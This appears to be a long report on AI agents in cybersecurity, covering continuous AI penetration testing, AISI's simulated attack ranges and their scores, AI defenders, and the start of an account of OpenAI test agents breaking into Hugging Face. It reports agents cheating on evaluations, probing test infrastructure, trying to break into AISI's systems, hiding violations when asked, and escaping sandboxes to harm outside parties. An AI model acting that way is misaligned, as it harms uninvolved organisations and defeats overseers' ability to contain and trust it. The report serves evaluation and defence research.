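Confirming and repairing flaws are the slow parts of this cycle, and AI has so far sped them up much less than the search. The Coordination Centre found that agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that weak filtering left the extra work to security teams that were already stretched. Confirmed flaws then joined the same repair queue as everything else.

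Suppose an organisation receives 17 valid findings a month, Red Agent's average, and can repair ten. After a year it has 84 known but unfixed flaws. In practice the number of monthly findings should fall, because the first scans pick up mistakes that have accumulated over years. But new code will add flaws, and better models will find old ones that earlier models missed.

A backlog is also a risk in itself, because an intruder who obtained the list of unrepaired flaws could exploit them. In May 2026 the NCSC warned that finding vulnerabilities could make an organisation less secure if it had no process for managing and fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The agency considers basic measures, such as installing updates and controlling access, more important for most organisations than hunting for zero-days, which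 are vulnerabilities the software's maker does not yet know about.

Its figures support that advice. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities entered the main public register in 2025, while the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers actually use grew by about 400, or 1 per cent of that number. Only about 40 of the 400 were zero-days when attackers first exploited them. An organisation that fixed flaws in order of discovery would spend most of its time on ones that nobody was attacking. However, these registers mostly cover flaws in products that many organisations share, rather than mistakes in one organisation's own settings, like the one AISI found.

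Organisations that never run an AI test will also come under pressure to fix flaws. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that AI will expose many hidden flaws in quick succession and force companies and governments to update their systems fast. The staff who install those updates are often the same people who would have to fix whatever an in-house agent finds.

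### Should the testing ever stop?

Wiz's main argument for continuous testing is that a yearly penetration test describes a system on one day, and the next software release can make it out of date. This is a good argument because attackers can strike between annual tests and can use similar models. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that AI was finding flaws inside the British government that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to discover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*).

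But the argument supports testing after every important change, which does not require an agent to attack live systems around the clock. An organisation with a good staging copy could run most of its tests there. Some live testing is still worth the risk, because copies are imperfect and will not include forgotten servers, but the organisation can keep it small and schedule it for quiet hours.

Disruption is the most obvious risk of live testing. Even careful human testers sometimes bring a system down, and an agent that works all year has many more chances to do so. Wiz has published no figure for how often Red Agent causes an outage or damages data. A permanent tester also sets off the same alarms as a real intruder. Security staff must either investigate each alarm or set their monitoring to ignore the agent, in which case an attacker who imitated the agent could go unnoticed.

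The access that makes such an agent effective also makes it dangerous. Red Agent draws on its customers' code repositories, cloud settings and network information, and produces a record of their weaknesses. Anyone who took control of it would have that record and an agent that could exploit the weaknesses. The NCSC advises organisations to consider what permissions they give a model, whether it can access live systems, how long its supplier keeps their data and which country's laws apply. These questions matter more for a permanent service than for a two-week project, since the owner can withdraw access once the project ends.

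Responsibility for mistakes is less settled. If an agent deletes data or strays into another company's systems, the customer who switched it on, the vendor who built it and the developer of the underlying model could each blame the others. Straying is a realistic possibility because when Red Agent finds a leaked password or key for an outside service, it contacts that service to check whether the credential still works and what it unlocks. The customer can permit the use of its own credentials, but the service runs on another company's machines.

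In AISI's supervised tests, a researcher approved every action, so a person was accountable for each one. Red Agent scanned 350,000 systems and other assets on its busiest day, too fast for anyone to approve each step. A customer therefore has to agree in the contract, before the first scan, which systems are off limits, who can stop the agent and who pays if it does damage.

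## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI mainly tests other developers' models and needs a target that stays the same from one model to the next, so it uses cyber ranges. The two with the longest public record are The Last Ones, a simulated company network, and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system (a computer system that runs physical equipment such as pumps).

### Inside The Last Ones

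Experts build a range by arranging machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of attack steps, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Last Ones range has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four subnets. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords or other credentials. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the agent has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. The exercise does not include getting into the company from outside, for example by tricking an employee.

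AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the Institute's study of seven models on both ranges, estimated 14 hours. Because these estimates differ so much, comparisons between an agent's speed and an expert's can only be rough.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but it went unsolved for longer. Part of the route runs through ordinary office computers, so an agent can fail before it reaches the industrial equipment.

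AISI says that SpecterOps, an American security company, contributed expertise in designing and building both ranges. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, a sales page, advertises scenarios based on attacks that the company's staff have carried out in clients' networks. The individual weaknesses should therefore be realistic, but every scenario has a known route to the end, which a real network may not have. SpecterOps also sells ready-made ranges to AI developers, and if a developer trained a model on a range, that range would no longer be a valid test of the model. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are purpose-built, which lowers that risk.

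### Steps, tokens and attempts

AISI scores an agent on The Last Ones by counting how many of the 32 steps it completes and averaging the count over its runs. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model before April 2026. The step count can overstate progress because the steps are not equally hard. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 steps (69 per cent), but AISI estimated that those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 expert hours (43 per cent).

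AISI also limits how much text the agent can process in one run. The limit on The Last Ones is 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The token limit has a large effect on the score. In the seven-model study, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59 per cent, and progress had not levelled off. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens. A 59 per cent gain would take it to 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI later reported for the full budget, so the tenfold increase added about six steps. If the pattern held, a billion tokens would bring the average to about 21 steps, which would cost roughly $850 a run and require no extra skill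 from the operator.

An agent that hits the limit may therefore have lacked budget rather than ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish scores across a wide range of budgets, because these indicate what attackers with different amounts of money could do. The researchers, all at AISI, deliberately kept their methods simple. On the cyber tasks, the agent was told whether it had finished but not whether it had made partial progress. A better scaffold would probably raise the scores, so they are more likely to understate the agent's ability than overstate it.

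In its main comparisons AISI gives most models ten runs at the full budget. Some older ones, including Claude Opus 4.5, had only five.

### Results from 2024 to the summer of 2026

The first study tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. No model finished The Last Ones. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

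Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete runs.

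Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck on the office-type computers, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher figures. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. The results differ because Anthropic had supplied a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, after the first evaluation. Both 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 therefore appear in print as Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones, and each is correct for its own checkpoint. AISI notes that a large jump in ability does not always come with a new model release, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a test done shortly before launch.

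OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, or 3 of 10, according to AISI's May post. The Decoder reported that by July OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the best result on the range, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

All of these are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it, so its developer cannot withdraw it or make users keep its safeguards. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights within days. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, and 28.5 for the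 strongest American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off safeguards on the American models.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, the share of runs it would finish if AISI repeated the test indefinitely. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent will often finish two or four runs out of ten instead of three. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. A model with a true rate of 11 per cent would still finish three or more runs in about one in eleven sets of ten runs, and a model with a true rate of 60 per cent would finish three or fewer in about one in eighteen.

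The table applies the same calculation, a 95 per cent Wilson interval, to the main results on The Last Ones.

| Model | Runs finished | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

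The ranges for Kimi K3 and the first Mythos checkpoint overlap from 11 to 40 per cent. On these counts alone, the two models could be equally good, or Kimi K3 could be better.

From The Last Ones alone, the improvement between the two Mythos checkpoints is also uncertain. Together, the checkpoints finished nine of 20 runs. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide those nine successes with a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, because the first checkpoint had not finished it.

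The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished runs, because a run that stops at step 25 raises the average more than one that stops at step 5. The joint test's conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models seems sound. It is based on the gap between 17 and 28.5 steps and on a separate set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, in which the strongest models achieved the most serious outcome 20 times on average and Kimi K3 never did.

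More runs would help. Reliably telling a true rate of 10 per cent from one of 30 per cent takes about 60 runs of each model. At the price of an Opus 4.6 run, that would cost roughly $5,000 per model, which a government institute can afford. Finding staff to read the records of 60 long attacks is harder, but the reading is necessary because an agent can reach a passing score without doing the task.

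### Agents that break the rules

AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means reaching a passing score by a route the task's designers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, calls it cheating and defines that as an action outside a task's scope, or one the rules forbid, that an agent takes to reach the goal through a shortcut or unintended solution. The term "cheating" does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

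The researchers studied agents on the Institute's capture-the-flag tasks and did not prompt any model to cheat. A second AI model read each agent's reasoning and actions and marked any violations. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor can still miss cases, so its counts are minimums.

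Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Stronger models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's ability. Some agents looked for published solutions, while others attacked machines that were not the target or probed the software that ran the test.

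In one case, AISI set up a task incorrectly, leaving it with no solution. The agent kept trying and eventually used a service outside AISI's systems to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

When asked afterwards, the agents did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the violation either, and in some cases it showed a model considering whether an action would be cheating and then going ahead.

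An undetected shortcut inflates an agent's score, and evaluators must decide how to count a detected one. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, solves 50 honestly, passes 14 by cheating and fails 36. Counting the 14 as successes gives a score of 64 per cent, counting them as failures gives 50 per cent, and discarding them gives 50 out of 86, or 58 per cent. None of these scores clearly measures the agent's true ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have found the honest solution if the shortcut had been closed. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had serious difficulty with this problem when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. On a range with ten runs, misclassifying one success changes the score by ten percentage points.

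AISI checks the transcripts from its published evaluations by hand and believes that no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. This is reassuring about the scores for The Last Ones, but it depends on people noticing the cheating, which AISI expects to become harder as models improve.

### What a finished range leaves open

Even an agent that completes The Last Ones without cheating has beaten an easy target. No security team watches the network, and it lacks defensive tools that many companies have. Setting off alarms doesn't lower an agent's score. The designers also put weaknesses there on purpose, so an agent that keeps looking has a route to find.

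AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once given access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

The result matters to the many real organisations that are small and weakly defended. But the range has about 20 machines, whereas the university network in the Stanford study had about 8,000, and an agent on a real network may spend much of its time on machines that don't help it advance. A large network also has more forgotten servers and careless settings to exploit. It is hard to know in advance which effect is stronger.

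In April AISI announced that it would build harder ranges, including some with active monitoring and a response to intruders. Its first big step was to remove the planted attack route. Other researchers have built ranges with defenders.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a path for attackers. An agent's task was to take administrative control of the company's research systems, and nobody knew beforehand that this was possible.

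On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

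The small samples matter less here because the results are so lopsided. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible only with a true success rate of about 76 per cent or more, whereas the best result in the earlier table is compatible with rates as low as 31 per cent. Results on The Last Ones had shown little sign of such a gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, probably because a model near the top of a 32-step scale has little room left to improve.

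*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its five-hour figure from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but AISI spent those months designing, building and securing the network rather than attacking it.

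AISI found the models' methods more striking than their speed. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where known techniques had been enough.

AISI lists several weaknesses in the result. Zero Energy had automated protection but still no security team to respond. The builders had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections to set up the range, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

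The most important flaw was a network misconfiguration that gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no credentials, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but not that they can break into one. AISI's next version will test the two starting points separately.

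The mistake also makes it harder to judge whether an agent cheated. A reviewer can compare an agent's route through The Last Ones with the intended one, but Zero Energy has no intended route, so only the written scope separates an inventive attack from a forbidden shortcut. The scope for this kind of range therefore has to be much more precise. AISI counts the runs as successes from a better starting position, which seems fair, since the agents found the opening in the network they had permission to attack.

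### Why AISI still uses ranges

Separate puzzles can no longer rank the strongest models. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had done the same with five of them. Each task was estimated to take an expert more than eight hours. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to measure a trend. Puzzles also don't test whether a model can combine many skills over hours or days.

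A live network would be more realistic, but its owner would have to accept repeated attacks by unreleased models with their safeguards off. Ranges carry risks too. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing on two ranges, one old and one new, used their internet access to act against real people, and the Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened security. Internet access was off throughout testing on Zero Energy.

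Ranges also give the government some warning of what will soon be freely available. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The ranges contributed less to this estimate than the puzzles because AISI has so few ranges. A range also can't show why a model stalled. The model may have lacked hacking skill or been unable to stick to a long plan.

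The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), suggests that the gap has held. It tests Moonshot's latest open-weight model against an Anthropic model from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts on a small company network called Doing Life, and Claude Mythos 5 finished 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model finished Zero Energy. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and AISI did not have to modify Kimi to get it to cooperate.

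"Comparably" is a fair word for scores of 3 and 2 out of ten, but true success rates of 15 and 50 per cent could produce the same scores, and either model could have the higher rate. This uncertainty makes little practical difference to defenders, because a model that anyone can download took over a simulated company network without human help. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

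## Research ranges with detection and active defenders

An organisation that attacks its own network needs to know whether anyone would notice an intruder and stop it in time. A range like The Last Ones can't test this, because nobody is watching it. Other researchers have added decoys, alarms and AI defenders to simulated networks. Their results depend heavily on how much disruption the defender is allowed to cause.

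### A copy of the Equifax breach

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated network modelled on the one in the 2017 Equifax breach and had language models attack it. Intruders in that breach stole the data of about 147 million customers from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, according to CIO Dive.

Companies rarely publish the layout of their networks, but congressional investigators had documented this breach in detail. The intruders entered through a flaw that had been public for two months, found unprotected passwords on a web server and used them to reach 48 databases. None of these steps was advanced. The damage came from combining them, which a tester who examined each machine separately could have missed. Singer and colleagues add that a full exercise might have shown Equifax that nobody was monitoring its alarms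 for data leaving the network.

The Equifax copy is one of the researchers' 40 networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. They first gave models an ordinary command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. Claude Sonnet 4, the best performer, reached an important machine or database in only 3 of the 40 networks. Models working this way wasted effort on irrelevant tasks and got commands wrong.

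The researchers then built Incalmo, a scaffold that lets the model plan by choosing among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, which separate programs carry out. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. On the Equifax copy, Incalmo took data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes. When the researchers removed the five tasks and left only smaller predefined actions, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks.

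The count of 37 is generous, because a network counted as a success if the model collected at least one important asset in one of five attempts. Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, but collected every important asset on only nine. The programs also contained working attacks on known flaws, and Anthropic, a partner in the research, acknowledges that the team built some of the tools with these networks in mind. So the 2025 models could plan a long intrusion, provided other software did most of the technical work.

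Newer models need less of this help. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the Equifax copy with ordinary tools in two of five attempts, although it made no real progress without the toolkit on five of nine networks.

None of these networks had a defender. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) reports a critical gap in research on how agents perform against defenders who respond.

### Decoys and alarms

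*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of ranges from Fudan University in China that adds some of the missing defences. The collection divides an attack into two stages. In the first, the agent attacks 15 real web applications from outside, with 110 vulnerabilities between them, 36 of which the researchers planted. In the second, the agent starts from an entry point and tries to spread through eight company-style networks with 156 internal machines, 113 of which lead nowhere.

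Some of the networks have antivirus software that blocks suspicious files. Some have honeypots, which are decoy services that no legitimate user has a reason to access. In some networks, an AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins.

The researchers gave three attempts to each of six combinations of model and scaffold: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and four Chinese models. An agent had up to 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network, with a two-hour limit for either. GPT-5.5 did best, on average exploiting 16.1 per cent of the web flaws and taking 31.7 per cent of the targets on the internal networks. Opus 4.7 scored 14.5 and 15.0 per cent, excluding 12 attempts that ended in refusals. The Chinese models scored between 3.0 and 12.4 per cent on the web applications and between 5.7 and 13.0 per cent on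 the networks.

An intruder may need only one good web flaw to get in, so these figures don't mean that spreading through a network is easier than breaking in. Detailed hints raised GPT-5.5's rates to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. Finding the weak spot was therefore a large part of the difficulty, as it had been for ARTEMIS at Stanford.

Results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web flaws in three attempts, but only 17 of them more than once. On the internal networks, its success rate rises from 31.7 to 43.9 per cent if every target reached in at least one of the three attempts is counted. A clean report from a single run is therefore fairly weak evidence that a company's systems are secure.

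Liu and colleagues write that the agents also repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in logs, which could expose a real attack. Antivirus software did not always stop the agents. The paper doesn't report how many warnings there were, when the first one appeared, or how the agents performed on the same networks without defences. Readers can't tell whether the warnings would have come early enough to prevent damage.

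### AI agents as defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared the same networks with and without a defender. In what they call a dynamic cyber range, a second AI agent defends the network during the attack. It reads logs and traffic, and can change firewall rules, stop programs, replace passwords, cut off machines or set up decoys. On the professional ranges, the defender has a map of the network and the administrators' passwords, while the attacker has to discover everything. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

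The first tests used two of the Carnegie Mellon networks, with an hour for each run. On a six-machine version of the Equifax copy, the attacker captured all six flags when there was no defender. A defender on one web server only reduced that to four, because a second web server offered the same way in. With a defender on every machine, or one central defender with access to all of them, the attacker captured none. On a network of 30 machines, it captured 20 flags with no defender, between 18 and 21 with a defender on one machine, and none against the other two defences. The central defender never cost more than $6.41 a run.

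On the larger network, however, the wider defences worked by making every server unreachable. A company can't do that to its web shop or payroll system for long. Nobody was using the test servers, and the researchers did not count the disruption against the defender.

They then moved to two professional ranges and gave the defender a 30-minute head start. On a simulated company network, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines in just over four hours when unopposed. With Opus 4.6 defending, it compromised six in twelve hours, which was still enough to control the network's user accounts. The defender had replaced passwords across the network but neglected to secure its own monitoring system, which then helped the attacker.

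The other range simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. With no defender, the attacker eventually took over both organisations, after about 48 hours spread over several sessions. With either model defending, it took no machines, but the researchers stopped those runs after about seven and five hours, when the attacker had stalled. A fairer comparison is with the attacker's first unopposed session, in which it took only three machines in about four hours.

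According to the paper's abstract, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. That range omits the single guards, against which the attacker still captured 60 to 70 per cent of the flags. It also omits a run on the company network in which alias2-mini lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that dynamic ranges will stay difficult because better models improve both attackers and defenders. That is attractive for training, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, since a lower score could mean a weaker attacker or a stronger defender. An evaluator could keep the defender fixed, but it would eventually become too easy for attackers to beat, as the static ranges did.

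### The cost of defending

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) counted disruption against the defender. They ran 134 two-hour episodes on a network of 37 machines in CRATE, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. In many episodes, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and set off false alarms. The intruder was an automated attack tool, not a language model.

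*COHORT* (2026) sorts automated defenders into scripted agents, planning agents, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents built on language models. Nyberg and colleagues trained two agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator and compared them with a simple rule that acted on every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in analysing logs. Defenders could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network, but they could not undo either action.

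Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost at each time step was:

cost = sum of (C + I) over compromised machines + sum of A over machines shut down

Blocking a machine's traffic lost the defender half as many points as shutting it down. Under these rules, a hasty defence can easily lose more points than a break-in. In an invented example, a server has C = 4, I = 4 and A = 3, and each time step lasts 30 seconds. If an intruder holds the server for the last half hour, the defender loses 60 × 8 = 480 points. A defender who shuts it down at the start because of a false alarm loses 3 points in all 240 steps, or 720 points.

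The table gives average total costs with simulated staff present, with the part that came from the defender's own actions in brackets. One version of the attacker headed straight for the payroll server, while the other explored more widely.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| People | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |
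| Rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 13,205 (11,770) | 14,270 (12,456) |

The people did best overall because they ignored more of the false alarms. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing scored slightly better than even the people did, although with three participants in that group the difference means little. That attacker compromised few valuable machines, and the scenario penalised lost service heavily. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that the penalties for attacks would have to be roughly 30 per cent higher before any of the automated agents became worth using against this attacker.

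The last agent in the table had the lowest attack costs of the three automated defenders but the highest total cost, because it stopped the intruder by shutting down much of the network. According to the paper's abstract, the trained agents were more efficient overall than the simple rule, but only the one trained with false alarms had a lower total cost. Against the direct attacker, adding simulated staff raised that agent's costs by about 80 per cent and roughly doubled those of the other two. An agent that does well on an empty network may therefore be a poor choice for a busy one.

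### Measuring a defence

A defender can use four measures:

- Time to detection runs from the attacker's first action until the defender recognises an attack.
- Steps completed before detection is the number of stages the attacker has finished by that moment, such as entering the network or reaching a second machine.
- Share of actions logged is the proportion of the attacker's actions that appear in the defender's records. If an attacker takes 200 actions and the logs contain 150 of them, the share is 75 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)
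- Time to containment runs from detection until the attacker can make no further progress.

All four require a full record of what the attacker did. Range operators can collect one automatically, and a red team can keep its own. After a real break-in, investigators have to reconstruct it from whatever the logs contain.

An action can also be logged without being detected. The monitoring system had already raised 4,157 alerts by the time Opus 4.6 identified the attack on the two organisations, 32 minutes after it began. A vendor could truthfully report the time of the first alert as its time to detection, even though nobody had responded to that alert.

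The four defended runs on the professional ranges show how the measures work together.

| Network | Defender | Time to detection | Time to containment | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | Never | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | Never | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | Never | Never | 0 of 15 |

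In the third run, the attacker was contained 32 + 16 = 48 minutes after it started. It had surveyed the outer machines but not entered any, so it had completed one stage before detection.

Time to detection alone was a misleading measure of how well alias2-mini defended the two networks. By that measure it was the best defender on the company network, where it detected the intruder six times sooner than Opus 4.6 did (the paper's abstract says ten times), but it protected the wrong things and later locked itself out of its own machine. It was the worst on the other network, where it never detected the attack, yet it lost nothing because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place.

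Whether 48 minutes is fast enough depends on the attacker. Incalmo needed 54 minutes to steal all the data from the Equifax copy, so a defender that took 48 minutes would have stopped it six minutes before it finished. On another Carnegie Mellon network, Incalmo took control of all 15 important machines in 12 to 18 minutes, so the same defender would have been at least 30 minutes too late. The networks and attackers differ, so this comparison is only illustrative, but a company can make a real one by timing an agent on a copy of its own network.

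After containing an intrusion, defenders still have to find everything the intruder changed. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten machines that intruders had already compromised. The models reliably found problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to find silent intrusions, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine.

A test should also include a run with no defender. At one stage CRATE's attack tool was malfunctioning, and Nyberg and colleagues credited their defending agents with stopping the attacks. They discovered the fault only when they compared the agents' results with those of a defender that did nothing. After that, they began each day by checking that the attacker could succeed unopposed.

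### From a range to a real organisation

Incalmo's results show the risk of relying on range scores. The system succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks but found nothing on Stanford's much larger live network. HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks* quotes Singer saying the system "only works under specific conditions".

Several features of these ranges favour the defender. In the dynamic ranges, the defending agent knew an attack was coming, had no other work to do and, on the professional networks, had half an hour to prepare. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it was noisy anyway, so they think their results probably overstate how well defenders detect intruders. A patient human intruder or a newer model might be much quieter.

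Real monitoring may also be worse than CRATE's. Its network had 586 detection rules in addition to the standard ones, and the researchers matched its alerts to types of attack after watching their own attack tool for a week. Few companies have alerts so closely matched to their attacker. In AISI's cloud test, the basic alerting system missed the autonomous agent entirely.

On the other hand, a real organisation has people who know what normal work looks like, which was a large advantage in CRATE. However, SC Media UK quotes Singer as saying that many defences rely on human operators and that he is unsure how well this will scale to machine speed. The CRATE results don't show whether human defenders can keep up with faster attacks, because its attack tool needed about two hours to reach its goals, while Incalmo often needed less than one.

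The findings that apply most widely are about specific mistakes. Protecting one server does little if an identical server next to it is unprotected, and a monitoring system needs as much protection as the machines it monitors. In an early version of the CRATE experiment, cutting off a suspicious machine also stopped its alerts from reaching the defender. A company can check its own network for these faults even if it doesn't know whether its attacker would be as noisy as the ones in the studies.

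Percentages from a research range transfer much less well to a real company. A company that wants to know its time to containment has to measure it with its own alarms and staff, during ordinary work. It could let an agent block one workstation automatically if someone can quickly reverse the decision, but require a person's approval before the agent shuts down a server that customers use.

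## OpenAI's July 2026 test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face; they did it while trying to pass the test.

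### What ExploitGym measures

The test was *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and similar browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may only crash the program, so the agent has to build a working exploit that runs the agent's own code and retrieves a flag the agent could not otherwise read.

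In the first published results, most tasks were not solved by any model. With two hours per task and the usual defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17 per cent) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13 per cent). Some tasks may have no solution because, unlike the flaw planted in a capture-the-flag puzzle, a real flaw that crashes a program may not let an attacker do anything worse.

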